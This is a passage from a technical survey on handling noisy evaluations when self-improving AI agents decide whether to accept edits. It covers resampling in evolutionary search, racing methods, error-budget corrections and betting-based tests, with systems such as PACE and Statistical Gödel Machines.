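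The sign test also assumes that the number of items was fixed in advance. If a loop checks the p-value ten times at equal intervals and accepts as soon as it falls below 5%, it will accept a candidate no better than the incumbent about one time in six. Adding items after a failed test has a similar effect. Stopping early requires a test designed for it, such as an e-process. In training contests, the equivalent trick is to repeat a run with new random seeds and report a lucky one. Prime Intellect, which ran autonomous agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, notes that speedrun results must clear a statistical noise floor to prevent this "seed hacking".

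Exempting supposedly harmless changes from the test is risky too. The main NanoGPT speedrun waives its significance requirement for changes that only make the code run faster. Records 22 to 25 entered under this waiver. Later testing showed that two of them, and probably all four, had a mean loss of 3.281, just above the limit. The maintainer, Keller Jordan, thinks the cause was a change he made to some numerical constants while re-timing record 21. He had expected the change to improve the loss slightly.

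## Re-running noisy evaluations in evolutionary search

A loop with a fixed number of runs can use them to test each candidate many times or to try more candidates. Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied this choice since the 1980s. Their algorithms keep one or more solutions, change them at random and select the versions that score best, so noisy scores cause much the same selection errors as in a self-improvement loop. Most of the results concern run-to-run noise.

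### More runs or more candidates

Averaging $m$ independent runs divides the standard deviation of run-to-run noise by $\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four runs and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, showed that less accurate evaluations can make a search more efficient, because the time saved can go into testing more candidates. Their case study used a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of solutions, to align digital images.

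Suppose a loop can do 16 test runs per round and picks the candidate with the highest average score. The candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a single run has a noise of 2 points. The table gives the winner's expected lead over the average candidate, in points.

| Candidates | Runs each | Real lead | Measured lead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 1 | 0.79 | 3.95 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.82 | 2.47 |
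| 4 | 4 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The first three options produce nearly the same real progress but exaggerate it by very different amounts. The winner's measured lead is five times its real lead with one run per candidate, and twice its real lead with four. Fewer candidates with more runs each are therefore better for someone who has to report the gain as well as achieve it.

The table ignores the cost of writing a candidate. Miller and Goldberg included it in a formula that Yu, Goldberg and Sastry quote in *Optimal Sampling and Speed-Up for Genetic Algorithms on the Sampled OneMax Problem*. Let $\alpha$ be the cost of producing a candidate, $\beta$ the cost of one run, $\sigma_n$ the noise of one run and $\sigma_f$ the spread of true scores. The best number of runs per candidate is

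$$m^* = \frac{\sigma_n}{\sigma_f}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\beta}}.$$

The formula follows if the population size and the number of generations must both grow in proportion to the total standard deviation, $\sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2/m}$. The total computation is then proportional to $(\alpha+\beta m)(\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2/m)$. Extra runs raise the first factor and lower the second, and $m^*$ minimizes the product.

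If writing a candidate takes as much compute as running it once, the noise is 1.5 points and the spread is 0.5 points, the formula gives three runs per candidate. If writing a candidate takes only a ninth as much compute as a run, one run is enough. The formula assumes a genetic algorithm with a suitably sized population, so it is only a rough guide for a loop that tests one edit at a time.

Repeated runs average out noise explicitly. A large population does so implicitly, because it contains many similar solutions. If ten candidates all add a planning step to an agent's instructions, a lucky score for one tends to cancel an unlucky score for another. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, survey studies of both methods. In the limit of an infinite population, noise has no effect on selection in proportion to score.

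For a fixed number of runs, the studies disagree about whether it is better to evaluate each candidate repeatedly or to use a larger population. One found that a genetic algorithm did better with a larger population. But Beyer found that repeated runs worked better for an evolution strategy, an algorithm for numerical problems, on a simple bowl-shaped function. When the strategy combined several parents into each new solution, a larger parent population worked better. A loop that keeps only the top candidate makes little use of similar candidates' scores, so it has more to gain from repeated runs.

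Yu and colleagues also tested whether using less computation per evaluation reduces the total computation. In their problem, a solution is a string of 100 bits and its score is the number of ones, estimated from a random subset of the bits. When they sized the population to suit the noise, their model predicted that sampling one bit per evaluation would require examining a total number of bits within 1% of that for full evaluation. Small subsets saved work only when the population had been larger than necessary.

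### What to do with the incumbent's score

Suppose the incumbent's stored score is 3 points too high and each new run has 1.5 points of noise. The table gives the probability that the loop accepts a candidate that is truly 1 point better or worse than the incumbent, with one run per candidate.

| Incumbent's score | 1 point better | 1 point worse |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stored, 3 points too high | 9% | 0.4% |
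| One new run each round | 68% | 32% |
| One new run, margin of 3 points | 17% | 3% |
| Average of many new runs | 75% | 25% |
| Average of many new runs, margin of 2 points | 25% | 2% |

Comparing candidates with the incumbent's stored score rejects most of the good ones. Re-running the incumbent each round lets them through but also admits about a third of the bad ones. Requiring candidates to win by a margin, which Jin and Branke call threshold selection, keeps out some of those bad ones. The margin works better if the loop also averages the incumbent's new runs over several rounds, because the noise in the comparison then comes mostly from the candidate's score. This average should leave out the run that got the incumbent accepted, because that run was probably lucky.

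Most theoretical studies assume that the algorithm re-evaluates the incumbent at every comparison with a candidate. The usual reason, given in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024), is that a lucky stored score can stall the search for a long time. Two analyses of an ant colony algorithm, which builds routes through a network, support this concern. When path lengths were noisy, the algorithm essentially could not find shortest paths without re-evaluation, but it was highly robust with it.

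Another option is to discard the incumbent after every round. The $(1,\lambda)$ evolutionary algorithm creates $\lambda$ candidates and keeps the best of them, even if it scored lower than the incumbent. The algorithm loses little progress if at least one candidate is an unchanged copy of the incumbent. When each of $n$ bits changes with probability $1/n$, about 37% of candidates are copies, so with ten candidates about 1% of rounds have none. A language model asked for improvements will rarely return an unchanged copy, so a self-improvement loop would have to add one and evaluate it again.

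Storing every candidate's score, a common way to avoid repeat evaluations, also weakens implicit averaging. In *Heuristics for Sampling Repetitions in Noisy Landscapes with Fitness Caching*, Stonedahl and Stonedahl (2010) point out that two copies of a solution then share one score instead of contributing two independent trials. A larger population therefore doesn't help against the noise. The stored errors also create false peaks, solutions that look better than all similar ones only because of luck.

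Re-evaluation can nevertheless do more harm than good. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied LeadingOnes, a problem in which the score of a bit string is the number of ones before its first zero. Their algorithm changes one random bit and keeps the new string if it scores at least as high as the old one. With probability $q$, the scoring flips a random bit before counting. If the algorithm stores scores, it finds the all-ones string and scores it correctly in at most about

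$$\frac{(1+q)\,n^2}{(1-q)^2}$$

rounds on average. At $q=0.2$ this is $1.9n^2$, and without noise it is $n^2$. For a closely related algorithm that re-evaluates the incumbent, the time grows faster than any power of $n$ once $q$ grows faster than $(\log n)/n^2$.

On this problem, an unlucky flip near the start of a long run of ones gives a very good string a very low score. Re-evaluating the incumbent every round repeatedly exposes it to this error, and a much worse candidate can then replace it. A stored score that is too high does less damage. It means that noise flipped a single zero to a one during scoring, and a candidate that makes the same change will match the stored score.

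Antipov and Doerr expect similar results on other problems as long as the changes between candidates vary more than the noise. A loop doesn't meet this condition if its edits change the true score by half a point while its measured scores vary by 1.5 points between runs. Such a loop could run for a very long time before it produces an edit good enough to beat a lucky stored score.

### Which candidates to run again

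The simplest plan is to give every candidate the same number of runs, but this wastes runs on candidates that are clearly bad after the first few. Jin and Branke write that Aizawa and Wah were probably the first to change the number of runs during a search, using more in later generations or for candidates whose scores varied more.

A race drops bad candidates as soon as the evidence against them is strong enough. In *Hoeffding Races*, Maron and Moore use a race to choose among prediction models. At each step, all remaining models answer the same randomly chosen test item. The procedure updates each model's average score, computes an interval around it that should contain the true score, and drops every model whose best plausible score is below the leader's worst plausible score. The race ends when one model is left or the items run out.

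For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with a half-width of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

after $t$ items, where $\delta$ is the probability that this one interval misses the true score. The race checks many intervals, so it has to divide its overall error rate among them.

Suppose four candidates race over up to 1,000 items, and the loop checks them after every 100. Four candidates and ten checks make 40 intervals, so for an overall error rate of 5%, $\delta$ is $0.05/40$ and the half-width is $\sqrt{3.69/t}$. The table shows one possible race, with scores and half-widths in percentage points.

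| Items | Half-width | A | B | C | D |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 19.2 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 62.0 | 38.0 |
| 200 | 13.6 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 61.0 | out |
| 400 | 9.6 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 60.0 | out |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 79.6 | 75.1 | out | out |

After 100 items, A's true score is plausibly at least 61.8% and D's is at most 57.2%, so the loop drops D. After 400 items, A's lower limit is 69.9% and C's upper limit is 69.6%, so the loop drops C too. A's and B's intervals still overlap after 1,000 items. The race has used 2,500 evaluations, instead of the 4,000 needed to test all four on 1,000 items each.

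If the loop now picks A because its score is higher, the 5% error rate does not cover that choice. If B is the incumbent, the loop should keep it. As with the sign test, the guarantee also requires that the items did not influence the candidates.

Maron and Moore started most of their races with 95 models. On a robot control problem with 972 data points, the race needed 15,637 evaluations instead of 92,340 and left six models. On a problem about colliding pool balls, where many models were about equally good, it saved only 10% of the evaluations and left 75 models. Late in a self-improvement run, most candidates score close to the incumbent, so a race will save less than early on.

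Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible scores, which makes it very cautious. Bernstein races use the observed variance as well. For a paired difference with variance $V$ and a range of width $R$, one common form of the half-width is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(3/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}.$$

If A and B disagree on 10% of the items and A is truly 5 points better, separating them takes about 2,050 items with this bound and 5,900 with Hoeffding's at the same $\delta$. The second term makes the Bernstein bound wide at the start, so dropping a very bad candidate such as D would take longer.

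F-race, a method for tuning the settings of algorithms, ranks all remaining candidates on each problem instead of averaging their scores. It then applies the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, F-race compares each candidate with the best one and drops those that are significantly worse. The software package irace runs repeated races, each between the survivors of the previous race and new settings generated close to them. Such races usually run each test at an ordinary significance level without correcting for earlier tests. That is reasonable for saving computation, but surviving a race doesn't show, at that significance level, that a candidate is better. Ranks also contain little information on right-or-wrong items, where most candidates tie.

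Optimal computing budget allocation has a different aim, which is to maximise the probability of picking the best candidate with a fixed total number of runs. The method first runs every candidate a few times to estimate its average $\bar x_i$ and its noise $\sigma_i$. Let $d_i$ be the gap between candidate $i$ and the current leader. Each candidate other than the leader should get runs in proportion to $(\sigma_i/d_i)^2$, so a close rival gets many and a distant one gets few. The leader, $b$, should get

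$$N_b=\sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq b}\frac{N_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The method spends a small part of the budget in these proportions, updates the estimates and repeats. If noise is equal and three rivals trail the leader by 1, 2 and 4 points, the leader gets about 44% of the runs and the rivals get about 43%, 11% and 3%. The allocation is efficient for choosing among candidates, but it doesn't limit false acceptances, because the best candidate may be no better than the incumbent.

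UH-CMA-ES adjusts the number of runs according to how much noise changes the ranking of solutions. It extends CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws numerical solutions from a normal distribution and adapts the distribution to the ranks of their scores. In each generation, UH-CMA-ES evaluates a few solutions a second time and counts how many places they move in the ranking. It increases the number of runs per solution if they move more than a set limit and reduces it if they move less. Once the number of runs reaches its maximum, the method instead widens the distribution so that new solutions differ more from each other. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, selected this rank-change method as one of three promising ways to adapt the amount of averaging.

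The wider distribution suggests that when the effects of single edits are too small to measure, a self-improving agent could test several edits together instead of doing more runs. Their combined effect may be large enough to detect, but the agent can then accept a harmful edit because a useful one outweighs it.

### How much noise simple algorithms tolerate

Theorists have worked out how long simple algorithms take to find the best solution under different kinds of noise. The standard problem is OneMax, in which the score of a string of $n$ bits is its number of ones. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm flips each bit with probability $1/n$ and keeps the new string if it scores at least as high. Without noise, it finds the best string in time proportional to $n\log n$.

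One-bit noise flips a random bit with probability $p$ before scoring. The algorithm, which re-evaluates the incumbent, keeps its noise-free speed if $p$ is at most of order $1/n$. Its running time stays bounded by some power of $n$ if $p$ is at most of order $(\log n)/n$, but grows faster than any power of $n$ if $p$ is of higher order.

A rough calculation shows why so little noise can stall the search. When $k$ zeros remain in an $n$-bit string, a candidate that fixes one of them appears with probability about $k/(en)$, and one that breaks a one appears with probability about $1/e$. If the algorithm wrongly accepts 1% of the harmful candidates, losses balance gains when $k/n$ is about 1%, so progress on a 1,000-bit string stalls with about ten zeros left. A self-improvement loop also stalls when its false acceptances lose at least as much as its few remaining good proposals gain.

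The same algorithm performs poorly under Gaussian noise, a normally distributed error added to the score. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova report that it keeps its noise-free speed on OneMax if the variance is at most $1/(4\log n)$, but takes exponential time at a variance of 1. One extra correct bit raises the score by 1, so at that variance the noise's standard deviation equals the smallest real improvement.

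Averaging repeated evaluations can restore polynomial time. In *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization*, Bian, Qian and Yu (2019) cite a proof that averaging $4n^3$ evaluations is enough for any level of one-bit noise, and they prove the same for the median of $2n^3+1$. For 100 bits, these are four million and two million evaluations per score, but the proofs do not show that so many are necessary. If one string has one more correct bit than another, their expected scores are almost 1 apart, and no evaluation is off by more than 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, averaging about $4\ln n$ evaluations, or about 20 for 100 bits, keeps the probability of ranking them wrongly near $1/n$.

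The median works better than the average when a few scores are extremely wrong. Doerr and Sutton (2019), in *When resampling to cope with noise, use median, not mean*, consider noise under which a score has at most a $1/2-\epsilon$ chance of being too high by 0.5 or more, and at most the same chance of being too low by 0.5 or more, for some positive $\epsilon$. For whole-number scores, the median is then wrong only if at least half of the evaluations err in the same direction. This quickly becomes unlikely as evaluations are added, so a number of evaluations proportional to $\log n$ is enough to find the true score with high probability.

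The difference between taking the median and taking the average is clearest with Cauchy noise, which often produces enormous errors. The average of any number of Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, so averaging doesn't reduce the noise. According to Bian and colleagues, Doerr and Sutton proved that on OneMax with strong enough Cauchy noise, the (1+1) algorithm takes polynomial time with the median but super-polynomial time with the average. For an agent, the comparable error is a crash in the testing software. If four runs score 70, 71, 69 and 72 and a crash gives the fifth a 0, the average is 56.4 and the median is 70.

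The median can also hide real differences. Bian and colleagues construct a noise model in which the median does not rise with the true score, and under that model averaging works but taking the median fails. The same problem can occur on right-or-wrong tasks. If one version solves a task 60% of the time and another solves it 90% of the time, the median result for both is success, so taking the median for each task would erase the improvement. The median would also hide the fault if an edit made the agent itself crash in one run out of five.

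A moderate population can make repeated runs unnecessary. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova studied bit-wise noise, which flips each bit with probability $q/n$, for constant $q$, before scoring. The $(1+\lambda)$ algorithm creates $\lambda$ candidates per round, scores each once, scores the incumbent again and keeps the best. If $\lambda$ is at least a constant times $\log n$, it solves OneMax within a constant factor of its noise-free time. The same holds for the $(1,\lambda)$ algorithm, which discards the incumbent. An earlier proof for one-bit noise required a population larger than $n$.

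The proof relies on the winning candidate's apparent improvements being partly real. Suppose mutation flips each bit with probability $\chi/n$. If a bit in the scored version differs from the incumbent's, either mutation or noise probably flipped it, and the chance that mutation did is about $\chi/(\chi+q)$. When $\chi$ and $q$ are equal, about half of the differences are real. Selection therefore makes real progress on average, even though some of the improvements it selects for are noise.

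These theorems concern the time an algorithm takes to first reach the best solution. Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana (2017), in *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms*, call this measure problematic under noise. An algorithm can reach the best solution without anyone being able to tell, and then replace it with a worse one. For a self-improvement loop, the true score of the version it finally returns matters more.

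### Allocating tests among self-written agents

Some searches in which language models write the candidates now test some candidates more than others. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) describes a search over coding agents that edit their own code. The search keeps all agents in a family tree, and each step either creates a new agent from an existing one or tests an existing agent on one more task. Its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, tested a new agent on progressively larger sets of tasks if its first results looked promising.

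After $N$ tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only if the tree has at most $N^{0.6}$ agents. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, each tested about 15 times on average. The same 800 tests would have covered only 13 agents if each had been tested on all 60 tasks in the smaller experiment.

The search uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test. For each agent with $s$ successes and $f$ failures, it draws a number from a beta distribution with parameters $\tau(1+s)$ and $\tau(1+f)$, then tests the agent with the highest number. Agents with good records often draw high numbers, but an agent with few tests sometimes does too because its estimate is uncertain. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. As it grows, the draws vary less and the search concentrates on the agents with the best records.

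Giving more tests to agents that score well corrects lucky scores better than unlucky ones. The extra tests tend to bring a lucky agent's score down, but a good agent that fails its first few tasks may never be tested again.

The search chooses which agent to modify in a similar way, but it adds up the successes and failures of the agent and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues use this total to predict how good an agent's descendants can become, because the agent's own score predicts that poorly. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the total had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score, after they removed the results most directly tied to that descendant. The correlations were 0.44 and 0.29 for two earlier systems that relied on the agent's own score. Pooling the results is also a form of implicit averaging, since it bases the estimate on many more tests.

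At the end, the search returns the agent whose estimated success rate is highest at a low percentile. An agent that solved all of its first 10 tasks has a 1st percentile of about 66%, compared with 76% for one that solved 45 of 50. The search therefore returns the second agent, despite its lower average.

This caution also helps with an error that Wang and colleagues noticed when they ran tests in parallel. Easy tasks usually finish first, so agents with few results had scores that were too high. Many agents succeeded on their first ten completed tasks, and then their scores fell quickly. The error had almost disappeared after 50 tasks. The same error can occur in any loop that compares candidates before all their runs have finished. Comparing candidates only on tasks that both have completed can avoid it.

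With 800 tests, the final agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks, up from 40% for the initial agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% with the same number of tests but used more than twice as many processor hours. The two results differ by only two tasks out of 60, so the reduction in processor hours is the clearer result.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) instead collects pairwise comparisons from a judge and fits a Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one agent beats another depends on their relative strengths. The search uses the agents' ranks to choose which ones to modify. Each comparison improves the estimates for all agents linked by comparisons, so random errors partly cancel. But if the judge consistently prefers a certain style of code, more comparisons will only measure that preference more precisely.

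### The error that repeats leave behind

Test-set noise acts like such a consistent preference, so repeated runs don't remove it. Jin and Branke describe the same problem in engineering, where a search may replace an expensive simulation with a cheap approximation. The approximation makes the same error every time, so repeating it doesn't help, and the search has to return to the expensive simulation. The equivalent for a self-improvement loop is to test on new items.

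*Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning* treats a machine learning model's error rate on a batch of examples as a noisy version of its error rate on new data, provided that every evaluation uses an independent batch. In that case, a larger population can remove the effect of the noise. With one fixed test set, candidates that agree on most items also share most of their sampling error, so a larger population cannot average it out.

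The Huxley-Gödel Machine never gives an agent the same task twice, so further tests reduce both kinds of noise for that agent until it has attempted every task. But all agents draw on the same tasks, and the search still selects agents that suit those tasks. In a larger experiment with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, accuracy rose 8.2 points, from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a benchmark the search had not used, the same agent gained 5.3 points. This is evidence of real improvement, though the standard error is about 3 points if the two versions disagree on 20% of those tasks. The difference between the gains could come from overfitting, chance or differences between the benchmarks.

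Averaging repeated runs can speed up overfitting. In the earlier example, small edits each change the outcome on 20 of 1,000 items without changing true accuracy. Without run-to-run noise, the loop at first gains 0.18 points of false accuracy per round. If each score has 1.5 points of run-to-run noise, the loop often keeps the wrong edits, and the false gain built into the agent falls to about 0.04 points per round. Averaging 25 runs per score raises it to 0.13, because the extra runs help the loop find both real improvements and edits that merely suit the test items.

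## Dividing an error budget over many tests

A run that tests 100 useless candidates at the 5% level can accept about five of them. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) calculates that at least one false acceptance becomes more likely than not after 14 useless updates at 95% confidence per update, or after 139 at 99.5%. At any fixed level, a false acceptance becomes likely if the run is long enough. An error budget limits the probability of any false acceptance in the whole run, often to 5%, and gives each test a share of that total.

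### A known number of tests

The Bonferroni correction gives each of $K$ tests an equal share, $\delta/K$, of the budget $\delta$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of at least one false acceptance is at most $K\times\delta/K=\delta$, whether or not the tests are independent.

With a budget of 5% and 100 tests, each test has a level of 0.05%, and $z_\alpha$ in the sample-size formula rises from 1.645 to 3.29. For the earlier example of a 1-point gain with 10% disagreement, the required number of items is then

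$$n=\frac{(3.29+0.84)^2\times 0.1}{0.01^2}\approx 17{,}000,$$

up from 6,200. A test that is a hundred times stricter needs less than three times as many items, and with 1,000 tests the number rises only to about 22,000. Every candidate counts as a test, so a loop that tries eight per round for 100 rounds has to divide its budget by 800.

Small test sets can't support such strict levels. To reach 0.05% in the sign test, a candidate needs at least 11 wins and no losses, but a 40-item test usually produces fewer than 11 disagreements.

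The choice of test can raise the number of items needed far more than the correction does. For the same 1-point gain, Wu and colleagues' sufficient sample size for a test based on Hoeffding's inequality is about 180,000 items at the 5% level and 324,000 at 0.05%. The inequality assumes the largest possible variance, although 90% of the items are ties. *TAME* (2026), which describes an acceptance rule for self-improvement loops, reports the same pattern in runs with a level of 0.05/300 per step. The rule required a larger margin than two standard errors, and most of the difference came from Hoeffding's worst-case variance rather than the strict level. No accepted edit in these runs lowered the true average score.

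### An unknown number of tests

A run with no planned end can give its $k$-th test the level

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right).$$

The first $K$ levels sum to $\delta(1-1/(K+1))$, because all but the first and last terms cancel, so the total stays below $\delta$ however long the run lasts. The table shows the levels for a 5% budget and the number of items needed at each level to detect the same 1-point gain.

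| Test number | Level | Items |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.5% | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 17,300 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 27,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 38,000 |

Compared with a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, this schedule is more lenient for the first nine tests and stricter from the tenth on. If a run is likely to use all its tests, fixing the maximum number in advance makes the later ones easier to pass.

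Under this schedule, late candidates face the strictest tests, and they also tend to bring smaller gains. Wu and colleagues prove that an endless run can stop accepting changes altogether, even if good proposals keep coming. The proof assumes a limit on how strongly the results of one test can favour a real improvement over chance. In their simulations, capping the observations per test provides this limit. Earlier work on approving updates to medical software described the same loss of power.

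### Earning back part of the budget

Alpha-investing lets a run earn more error allowance by accepting candidates. The run starts with a small stock of allowance. A test at level $\alpha_k$ costs $\alpha_k/(1-\alpha_k)$ if it rejects the candidate and adds a fixed reward to the stock if it accepts. Let $V$ be the number of false acceptances and $R$ the number of all acceptances. If the starting stock and the reward are both 5%, the guarantee is

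$$\mathbb E[V]\le 0.05\,(\mathbb E[R]+1).$$

A run with many real improvements may therefore make several false acceptances, which Bonferroni would make very unlikely.

False-discovery-rate control limits the expected share of acceptances that are false, counting the share as zero if the run accepts nothing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies it to self-improving agents with a method called TRUST. If the run has already accepted $R$ changes, a test at level $\alpha$ takes only $\alpha/(R+1)$ from the budget. A false acceptance at that point can make up at most $1/(R+1)$ of all acceptances by the end, so the test adds at most $\alpha/(R+1)$ to the expected false share. These amounts never add up to more than the budget, so the expected false share stays within the budget too.

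If a 30% budget is divided equally over 30 rounds, the level is 1% before the first acceptance, 2% after the first and 5% after the fourth. TRUST also lets a language model assign more of the budget to promising candidates before their tests begin. The guarantee holds even if the model allocates the budget badly.

Gao and colleagues compared acceptance rules on three benchmarks with two models, using 200 validation items, 300 held-out items and five runs per setting. Under the greedy rule, 46% of accepted changes did not improve the held-out score, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. Average final gains differed much less, at 23.6 points for greedy and 24.8 for TRUST. Under TRUST's formal guarantee, an acceptance is false only if it lowers the true score by at least 10 points, which makes the test easier to pass.

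Wu and colleagues' method limits the risk of making even one false acceptance. Two versions of it accepted only three changes across all the runs, but this is weak evidence against limiting that risk, because both versions used Hoeffding or Bernstein bounds. On 200 items, Hoeffding's test requires a measured gain of more than 17 points even at the 5% level, before any division of the error budget.

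Limiting the false share over a whole run still allows most of the later acceptances to be false. After nine real improvements, TRUST's level can be ten times its starting value, and by then good proposals may have run out. If no candidate in the run is any good, every acceptance is false, so the guarantee limits the probability of accepting anything.

### Program speed-up in the 1990s

Researchers were already dividing error budgets among successive self-modifications in the early 1990s. Their programs learned rules to help them solve planning problems faster. A rule can shorten the search for a plan, but checking whether it applies takes time, so a program with many rules can end up slower. Researchers called this the utility problem.

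The system in *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) improved its set of control rules by hill climbing, adopting one change at a time. It used sample problems to estimate how much each change would improve average performance, and adopted the change only once a statistical test favoured it. It gave later tests a smaller error allowance to limit the risk of error over the whole sequence.

PALO, by Greiner and Jurisica (1992), in *A Statistical Approach to Solving the EBL Utility Problem*, used the same approach and added a guarantee about where the search ends. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final program performs within $\epsilon$ of a local optimum, meaning no single available change would improve it by more than $\epsilon$. Cohen, Greiner and Schuurmans, in *Probabilistic Hill-Climbing*, prove a similar guarantee for searches that can only estimate performance from random test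 cases. According to the University of Alberta's *Learning Effective Performance Systems*, PALO was applied to ordering the rules in a rule base and choosing landmarks for robot navigation, among other tasks.

PALO's guarantee covers wrongly stopping as well as wrongly accepting a change. It can cover both if the program can list and test every available change. A language model can propose endless edits, so a loop built on one can't show in this way that no improvement remains.

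### Testing by betting

The sign test needs a fixed number of items, but a betting test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the candidate each time the two versions disagree on an item. The gambler stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the current wealth, so a win multiplies it by $1+\lambda$ and a loss by $1-\lambda$. If the candidate wins a disagreement with probability $q$, the expected factor is

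$$q(1+\lambda)+(1-q)(1-\lambda)=1+\lambda(2q-1).$$

If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, $q$ is at most 1/2, so the expected factor is at most 1. The gambler's wealth is then an e-process, and no stopping rule can raise its expected value above its starting value.

This fact gives a bound on the error rate, known as Ville's inequality. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching a wealth of $1/\alpha$, or after $n$ disagreements if that comes first. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching $1/\alpha$. Those cases alone contribute at least $p/\alpha$ to the expected final wealth, which is at most 1, so $p\le\alpha$. Since this holds for every $n$, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ for a useless candidate is at most $\alpha$. At the 5% level, the loop can check the wealth after every item and accept the candidate once the wealth reaches 20.

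The size of the bet affects which gains the test can detect. With $\lambda=0.5$, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. A candidate with a 1-point gain and 10% disagreement wins 55% of disagreements, so the wealth tends to shrink. The test would accept this candidate at most 16% of the time, however many items it used. With $\lambda=0.1$, the wealth for the same candidate would reach 20 after about 6,000 items on average. Wu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among several values of $\lambda$ and add up the results, which is still a fair game.

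### PACE: controlling each decision

Shawn applied the betting test to self-improving agents in PACE, published in June 2026. PACE uses $\lambda=0.5$ and a significance level of 5%. In each round, it runs the incumbent and the candidate on one test item after another and skips ties. Each win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins, and rejects it if the items run out first.

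Shawn's main experiments used Qwen2.5 models that revised their instructions for grade-school maths. In the controlled regime, where a harmful instruction had been planted, PACE accepted only the removal of that instruction in all five runs with each model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE gained as much as the greedy rule. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with a standard deviation of 4 between runs, while greedy gained 54 with a standard deviation of 30 because it sometimes accepted harmful changes too. Early stopping cut paired evaluations with the smaller model by 18%, from 2,080 to 1,712.

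When the harmful instruction was milder, removing it could add about 18 points, but PACE gained only 14 on average. Greedy gained all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were false.

In the stochastic regime, where no large improvement was available, PACE accepted two changes in nine runs, while greedy accepted 13 to 21 per run. The reported error rates imply that the audit labelled both of PACE's acceptances false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy and none under PACE. A paired test with a fixed number of items also accepted less than one change per run, so most of the protection came from requiring statistical evidence, and betting mainly allowed early stopping.

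Shawn argues that controlling the error rate of each decision is enough, and that corrections over many tests miss too many real gains. A method that controlled the false-discovery rate accepted nothing in the stochastic runs. In the controlled regime, it missed the planted improvement entirely at the 1% level, and on 20 test items it captured only 41 of the 57 points. But the method used only one schedule, and others might have kept the improvement.

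PACE's false-acceptance rate in these experiments was probably well below 5%, because a 40-item test gives the wealth few chances to reach the threshold of 20 by luck. If a useless candidate and the incumbent disagree on 16 items, the wealth reaches 20 only 1.8% of the time. If 100 such candidates were tested independently, at least one would still pass in 84% of runs. Controlling the error rate of each decision is therefore enough only if an occasional false acceptance does little harm.

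### Statistical Gödel Machines: controlling the whole run

Wu and colleagues limit the probability of at least one false acceptance in a run. Their system can first screen candidates on development data without using the error budget. It then freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent and the test, and reserves an error level from the budget before it sees any confirmation results. The level counts as used even if the candidate fails or the program crashes. Otherwise the system could restart its count and repeat the test until a candidate passed.

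For the theorem, let $G_k$ be everything known before the $k$-th confirmation test. Let $H_k$ be the event that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the system accepts it. Whenever $H_k$ is true, the test must satisfy

$$P(A_k\mid G_k)\le\alpha_k.$$

Averaging over all possible histories gives $P(H_k\cap A_k)\le\mathbb E[\alpha_k]$. Adding these probabilities over all tests gives

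$$P(\text{any false acceptance})\le\sum_k\mathbb E[\alpha_k]\le\delta.$$

The tests may depend on each other, and the levels may depend on earlier results, as long as the levels always add up to at most $\delta$. If the scoring rule and the source of test items stay the same, the probability that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement is at least $1-\delta$.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where they knew the true scores. The simulated system calculated integrals numerically and could change how finely it divided each one. Its true score was the share of 36 functions it integrated to within a set tolerance of the correct answer. In each of 40 rounds, the system screened a new setting with eight randomly drawn comparisons. The experiment had 2,000 runs for each tolerance.

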